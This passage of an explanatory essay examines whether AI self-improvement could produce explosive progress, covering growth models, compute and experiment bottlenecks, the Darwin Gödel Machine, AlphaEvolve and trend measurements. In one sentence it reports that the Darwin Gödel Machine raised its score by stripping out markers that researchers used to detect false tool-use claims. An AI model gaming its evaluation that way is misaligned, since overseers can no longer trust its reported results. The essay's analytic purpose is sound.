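Ability therefore can't pass 56.25 × 1.28, or about 72, however many techniques the system finds. The exact limit is about 71.5.

Ability can grow without limit even when the multipliers shrink. If the amounts above 1 were 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, the first two multipliers would still be 5 and 3, but ability would pass 1,000 at the tenth technique and 10,000 at the twentieth. Because the two series start out alike, someone who had seen only the first few techniques would struggle to tell whether ability had a ceiling.

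Suppose the first technique takes 12 months to find, and greater ability speeds up the search for later ones. The table shows how long it would take to find the first five under different assumptions.

| What discoveries require | Constant multipliers | Shrinking multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount of thinking each time | 15 months | 16 months |
| The same thinking, plus 6 months of experiments that never get faster | 37 months | 38 months |
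| Five times as much thinking as the one before | 60 months | 261 months |

In the second row, the first technique still takes 12 months, half of which is spent thinking. With constant multipliers, the first row is an intelligence explosion, because the waiting times (12, 2.4, 0.48 months and so on) add up to only 15 months for infinitely many techniques. With shrinking multipliers, the system reaches 56 almost as soon, then runs out of room to improve. A ceiling limits the total gain from techniques but doesn't necessarily slow the early gains.

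Fixed experiment times rule out the explosion even if techniques never get weaker. Each experiment takes at least six months, so ability can grow at most fivefold every six months, which would still be extraordinarily fast. When discoveries get harder, the result depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about research in general, arguing that each advance can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner if the capacity to do the work grows fast enough.

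The multipliers are invented, but AlphaCode's six techniques, two of which produced nearly all the improvement, were closer to the shrinking case.

### When would software progress sustain itself?

Economists study the same question with equations in which ideas produce more ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard one, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is research effort:

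*growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) E^λ*

Here *θ* is a constant, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research, so that effort rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. Progress then speeds up by itself if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.5, every doubling of efficiency makes growth 7% faster. If *β* is 0.8 instead, every doubling makes growth 13% slower.

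Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI had reached this point. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. On their account it requires

*(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1*

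They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so the first term is 1. They estimated the last term at about 6.5, so the middle term has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

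The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain itself.

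This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The same paper cites another estimate, in which software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort grows at the same rate as before, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, the figure per point would be about 4%, too low on either estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that AI does more of the work, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough.

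A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress without causing runaway growth. If the first and last terms are right and the 9% figure is accurate, the product is about 0.56. In the long run, progress would then be about 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as with outside inputs alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes feedback through the economy, in which better AI produces income that can pay for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result shows only that the model's feedback is strong enough to keep growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

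### Experiments and other bottlenecks

The most common objection to these scenarios is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Faster thinking doesn't make a chip finish an experiment sooner. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and AI makes that part four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant thinking would only double its speed.

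Better thinkers might choose better experiments and so need fewer. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest. Economists have tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results are inconclusive.

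Some improvements also need large training runs before they help. In an extreme example from the appendix to their paper, capability is

*C = min(A, T) × T*

where *A* is the quality of the software and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. The transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests that real progress has been at least partly like this. But researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because those were the ones they were looking for, and automated researchers without more compute might look for different ones.

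Adding more researchers may also not speed up progress much, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Even a million AI researchers can't start on the later discovery until somebody has made the earlier one. Epoch AI points out that most economic models omit this limit and assume that enough researchers can produce progress at any speed.

AI will probably help with some parts of research much more than others, which could cause only a short burst of growth. Suppose training depends on two processes that initially use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any resources, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where improvements take few resources to test, such as getting more out of an existing model. New architectures take far more resources to test. If they are right, AI will speed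 up the search for add-ons before it speeds up the search for new architectures.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more skeptical. It predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that adding more agents to a problem produces more and more repetition. Coordination has slowed many large human projects too, although AI agents may get better at it.

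### Systems that improve themselves

The phrase "self-improvement" covers very different things. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes both models that revise an answer and systems that train on data they produced. Revising an answer usually doesn't help a model with the next problem. For techniques to compound, a system has to keep its improvements and use them to find more.

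The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own harness, the program around its language model. The software tests each new version on coding problems and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it picks a parent for the next edit. The language model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

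After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software repair problems, up from 20%. On another programming test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, a record of earlier attempts, and a step that compared several solutions. The improved harness also helped other language models, so the gain didn't depend entirely on one set of weights.

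The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so that improvements in coding couldn't improve the editing. It did worse than the full system, which is some evidence that improvements compound. But a human engineer would recognise most of the changes as ordinary good design, and once a harness has good editing tools, adding them again does nothing. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. In a separate experiment, the system raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims about tool use. An automatic search improves whatever the test measures, so if the test is flawed, scores can rise without real progress.

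AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The models' weights stay fixed during the search, and people have to supply the problem and the test. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

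AlphaEvolve also found a way to speed up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this created a feedback loop, but a very weak one. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said each turn of the loop took months.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for why such searches level off. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and then stops. A better robot can reach higher, but a second robot of the same kind adds very little. The paper roughly estimates that agents in March 2026 could make about as much progress on an optimization problem as a professional could in a month, after which the agents needed a stronger model or a better harness. If so, each generation of models brings a quick jump followed by a plateau, and the speed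 of progress depends on how often new generations arrive.

Measuring this requires comparing agents with people at the same cost. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, proposes finding the budget above which human researchers become the better investment. Its first test case is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement by people costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. An agent might make the first few improvements for much less money but be no help with later ones.

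In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that retraining limits how fast an AI could redesign itself. He estimated that all the high-end AI chips in the world at the time could do about 10²⁶ calculations a day. If a human-level system took 10²⁴ calculations to train, and each further level took ten times as many, the next two levels would take about a day and the third another ten days. If human level took 10²⁶, the first step alone would take ten days. The world has far more chips now, but the argument still holds for new architectures and base models. Retraining doesn't limit harnesses in the same way, though each version still has to be tested, and testing can be slow, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run.

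### Limits on reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reinforcement learning has brought rapid gains partly because developers used little of it at first and could increase it quickly. If it began at 2% of the cost of training the base model, as it may have for DeepSeek-R1, a company could increase it fiftyfold before it cost as much as the base model. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute by a factor of four to five a year. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

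Reinforcement learning also yields little information per attempt. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens, and if only 1% of attempts succeed, the average is about 0.08 bits. In ordinary text prediction, the model can learn from every token. Developers can improve the rewards, for example by scoring separate steps, but this is difficult in subjects without an automatic way to check the steps.

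Longer tasks make training slower too. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps. If every attempt had lasted an hour and the steps had run one after another, the attempts alone would have taken 433 days. Developers can overlap some of this work, and a more capable model may need fewer steps. But a model that had to learn from month-long projects would get feedback very slowly, even with unlimited chips.

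Thinking time has similar limits. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time a model doubles its thinking, ten such improvements require 1,024 times as much thinking. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning take almost three hours, and 100 million take over 11 days. That could be worthwhile for a new drug, but few people would wait that long for help with a spreadsheet. Faster chips and better training can reduce the time and money needed, and models can split some problems into parts and work on them in parallel. However, thinking longer eventually stops improving a fixed model's answers.

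### Has progress sped up?

Progress on broad tests has sped up since 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress since the speedup has therefore been fairly steady, as one would expect after a one-time change in methods. If each improvement strongly accelerated the next, the gains should get larger each year.

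The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which makes reinforcement learning and longer thinking likely causes, although OpenAI released the first version of o1 five months after the break in the trend. Companies were also spending more on computing and data. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 15 points is about what ten times as much training compute would add, so the index alone can't show how much of the rise came from techniques.

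METR's time horizons show a similar change. A model's 50% horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's older estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, and measurements from later in 2026 suggest a doubling about every four months, or eightfold a year.

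Longer horizons are harder to measure. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. With so few tasks, a model that solves half of all tasks of this length could easily score 13 percentage points too high or too low by chance. The topics are also public, so a company might train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. METR later added longer tasks, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. The measured horizons therefore can't show whether the predicted slowdown has begun.

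Evidence from inside the companies shows AI doing much more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Yet Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. These findings are compatible because code is only one part of research and more code doesn't always mean better code.

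In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if AI finished that 26% instantly, the remaining work would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. The limit would rise to 4 times if AI's share grew to 75%, and to 20 times at 95%, so automation could have a modest effect for years and then a large one within a few generations of models.

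In a note about the economics paper, two of its researchers at METR (2026) say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming. Forecasts also vary widely. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029, while people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and a system could have the ability Clark describes and still have to wait for its experiments to finish.
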